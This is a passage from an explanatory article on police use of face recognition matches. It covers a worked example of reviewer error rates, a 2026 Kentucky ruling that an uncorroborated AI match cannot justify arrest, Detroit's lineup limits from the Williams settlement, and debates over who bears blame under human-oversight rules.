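The table applies these rates to 1,000 candidates from a large gallery, of whom 10% are the right person, as in the earlier police search example. The last row adds phone or payment records, which are assumed to place 90% of the right people and 1% of the wrong ones near the scene.

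| Check | Right people confirmed | Wrong people confirmed | Confirmed candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One reviewer | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Two reviewers who make the same errors | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Two reviewers who are both often fooled by lookalikes | 81 | 135 | 38% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 81 | 81 | 50% |
| One reviewer, plus phone or payment records | 81 | 3 | 97% |

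Even if the reviewers' errors are independent, half of the people they both confirm are innocent, because nine in ten candidates were wrong to begin with. The rates are invented, but the reason one reviewer with records does better than two without them applies generally. A wrong candidate usually looks like the culprit but has no particular reason to have been near the scene.

In this example, police using such records would look into the movements of 270 innocent people to find 81 of the right people, so it makes sense to start with less intrusive checks.

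### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit for false arrest and malicious prosecution against Ryan Kilmer, a police detective in Florence, Kentucky. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, describes the case. Police arrested Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque.

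Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. Face recognition software reports only that two pictures look alike, not that anyone has committed a crime. A person has to decide whether the resemblance makes someone a suspect.

The judge also denied Kilmer qualified immunity for now. This doctrine protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right, and Kilmer argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation. When deciding whether to dismiss a case this early, judges assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. No court has yet found that Kilmer relied on the match alone, and he denies wrongdoing. He can raise immunity again once both sides have presented evidence. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

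Corroboration has to come from evidence other than the two photographs the software compared. A person who looks at them again can rule the suspect out, but finding the faces similar only repeats the software's reason for choosing him. The investigator who told Robert Dillon he was convinced after comparing a mugshot with the footage had not corroborated the match. A useful test is whether the evidence would probably have looked different if the suspect were an innocent lookalike. Records of where Osorio was when someone presented the cheque pass this test.

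Osorio's complaint alleges that his local police department's policy already treated matches only as leads. The ruling exposes officers to lawsuits, which may give them a stronger reason to follow such policies. But American cities usually pay the damages for their officers, so much of the pressure would fall on the city.

Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. Dillon's lawyers now make a similar complaint, alleging that police also had face recognition results that contradicted the match and never showed them to the judge who signed the warrant (Torpey, 2026, *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*).

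A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, ID Tech reports. In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) proposes regulating police face recognition through special warrants. Requiring a warrant for the search itself could reduce the number of searches and therefore the number of false candidates, but the judge could not check a match because the search would not yet have produced a candidate.

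### Detroit's limits on lineups

The Kentucky ruling does not decide whether a witness provides the missing corroboration by picking the matched person from a photo lineup. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams addresses that question directly.

Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had matched a still from the shop's camera with his driving licence photo, and a security contractor then picked him from a lineup. Although this looked like an eyewitness identification, the contractor had seen only the footage, not the theft, and so was comparing the same face with the same recording again.

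The city settled in June 2024 and paid $300,000, according to Newswav's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. It also agreed to several limits:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result.
- They may not arrest anyone solely because of a lineup that directly followed a face search.
- Before they put a matched person in a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
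- They must train officers in the technology's risks and audit earlier cases in which they used it to obtain arrest warrants.

The third limit does the most to prevent mistaken identifications, because it requires other evidence before a witness picks someone. After that, an officer may see little need to look for more evidence.

These limits go beyond what another judge required of Detroit police in the case of Porcha Woodruff. Police arrested her in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of involvement in a carjacking. A face search had led them to put her photo in a lineup, and the victim picked her. In August 2025, the judge ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer she sued lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The officer was not immediately aware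 of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice.

The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief in that case that an identification based solely on a face search result is inherently suggestive. The settlement would have required police to have other evidence against Woodruff before they showed her photo to the victim, but they arrested her before it was reached.

"Independent and reliable evidence" could still be very weak. If police search a statewide gallery and the candidate lives in Detroit, his address makes him somewhat more likely to be the culprit, but hundreds of thousands of other people live there too. The rule will work only if supervisors and judges insist on evidence that connects the person to the particular crime.

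There is little public evidence on how well Detroit police comply. The Associated Press reported in 2025, in a story carried by Newswav, that they no longer arrest people solely because of face recognition results, but that describes the policy and doesn't show how often officers follow it. An auditor could measure compliance by checking, for every lineup that followed a face search, what other evidence was already in the file when the witness saw the photos.

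### Who takes the blame

Rules like these make clear who is accountable for acting on a match. In Jacksonville Beach and Fargo, officials could each point to a check that someone else was supposed to have made. The rules also slow police down, which often does little harm. More than seven months passed between the search that produced Dillon's name and the application for his arrest warrant, ample time to look for other evidence. The rules can also leave a record, such as a log of each reviewer's answer, that lets an auditor trace a mistake. California's law on AI-written police reports does much the same by preserving the first draft.

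The main objection is that such rules can shift the blame to a reviewer who could not have caught the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the reviewer protects the system and the organisation that chose it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give false reassurance about faulty systems. He argues that agencies should have to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

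Article 14 partly answers this objection by requiring the two reviewers to have competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the person overseeing it followed the instructions. But the two-person rule does not mention time or access to other evidence, so even a trained reviewer with only two blurry pictures may follow every instruction and still confirm the wrong person.

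Whether the blame is fair depends on what the person could have checked. If Osorio's allegations are true, Kilmer could have investigated where Osorio was before seeking a warrant, so it is reasonable to hold Kilmer responsible. It is much less reasonable to blame someone who had a few seconds to compare a passer-by with a watchlist photo. The organisation that set the threshold, accepted poor images and allowed so little time had more power to prevent that mistake, so it should bear more of the responsibility.

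An organisation can also test whether its second reviewer is useful by mixing 200 known false matches into the ordinary work, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 60 of them. If their errors are independent, about 18 of those will be the same, and the second reviewer will catch about 42 of the first one's mistakes. If 50 are the same, the second reviewer will catch only ten.
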